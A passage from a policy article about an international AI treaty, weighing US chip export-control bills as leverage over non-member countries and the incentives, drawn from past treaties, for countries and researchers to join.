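A treaty's members would also have to deal with countries that never joined. The draft would start by cutting off their supply of AI chips and the equipment to make them. The United States already restricts sales to China, but to keep its military and commercial lead and not to enforce a treaty. Congress is now close to putting tighter restrictions into law through the annual defence bill, which includes three measures:

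- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also try to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or some other way to detect diversion.
- The Match Act would press allies to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. The original bill gave the Netherlands, Japan and others 150 days to agree before Washington extended its own rules to their companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

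On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include all three measures in the defense bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to pass the final bill, and the president has to sign it, before the measures become law. Late in the talks, negotiators softened the Match Act so that foreign companies could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. By mid-November the Trump administration had contributed wording and technical advice without endorsing the measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). OpenAI and Dario Amodei support all three, The Business Times reports.

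#### The case for controls

Export controls on chips could give American developers time to slow down without losing their lead, as Amodei hopes. They could also let Washington offer China chips in return for accepting limits and inspections.

That second argument works only if the president can lift the controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the MATCH Act, in its mid-2026 form, would stop any future administration from ending the existing equipment controls on its own. China would then have reason to doubt any American offer to relax them. Congress could preserve the leverage by letting the president suspend the controls for a country that accepted verified limits on AI. The ban on Blackwell sales is easier to bargain with if it lapses after 18 months, because Washington could offer not to renew it.

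The Chip Security Act could directly help a treaty, since inspectors would need to know where chips are. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to adopt software that can track the chips' location. A Chinese buyer might reasonably suspect that American tracking software could also spy, so a treaty would need a version that both countries could examine.

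#### The case against controls

A former congressman who helped tighten controls on satellites in 1998 now regrets the effect. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he writes that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, which hurt the American industry. He sees the same thing happening with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

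Beijing was already trying to make its own advanced chips before the United States restricted AI chip sales in 2022, so the figures don't prove that controls caused the growth. But they show that the leverage may not last. If a Huawei chip did only a quarter of the useful work of the chips in the 29-day example, six months of shipments would be equivalent to 143,000 of those chips. Foreign inspectors would also find it harder to trace chips that China designed, made and sold at home.

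The other objection is that controls remove China's reason to cooperate, because new restrictions make any talk of shared safety sound insincere. But the talks have survived so far. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the chip rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres serving Chinese companies. Trump still spoke of joint guardrails when he returned. This is weak evidence that talks can survive controls, since the two sides have not agreed on any limits that would require China to give anything up.

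Controls are therefore most useful as leverage in the next few years, while China still wants American chips and can't make enough of its own. They would do less to stop a country that already had many chips. If a holdout owned 50,000 of the chips in the example and lost a fifth of its working chips each year without replacing them, it would still have 25,600 after three years. That would be enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 113 days.

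### Reasons to join

Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could persuade nearly every other country to join. In their proposal, the main benefit of joining is that a country can keep using its AI chips under supervision. Other benefits include security and access to AI infrastructure. A country that only wanted AI for its hospitals and businesses would give up little except some privacy.

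The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined rewards with pressure. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and in 1990 its members created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members of an AI treaty could similarly pay for data centres in countries that accepted inspections. But the Montreal substitutes did much the same job as the chemicals they replaced, whereas a country that thinks superintelligence would make it rich or unbeatable would see existing AI as a poor substitute.

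Promises of security are hard to make believable. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain gave it security assurances in 1994, and Russia invaded it anyway. A government that has watched this may prefer benefits it can use immediately, such as chips, to a promise of protection later.

Individual researchers also need a reason to comply, because a ban would put some of them out of work and a country that stays out might hire them. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The draft cites the center as a model for AI researchers, though paying them would probably cost far more.

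Countries may also be more willing to accept a limit that can end. Finke examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely allowing more development. A country that expected to eventually benefit from advanced AI would then have less reason to stay out. But developers who expected the limits to end might spend the period preparing to race again.
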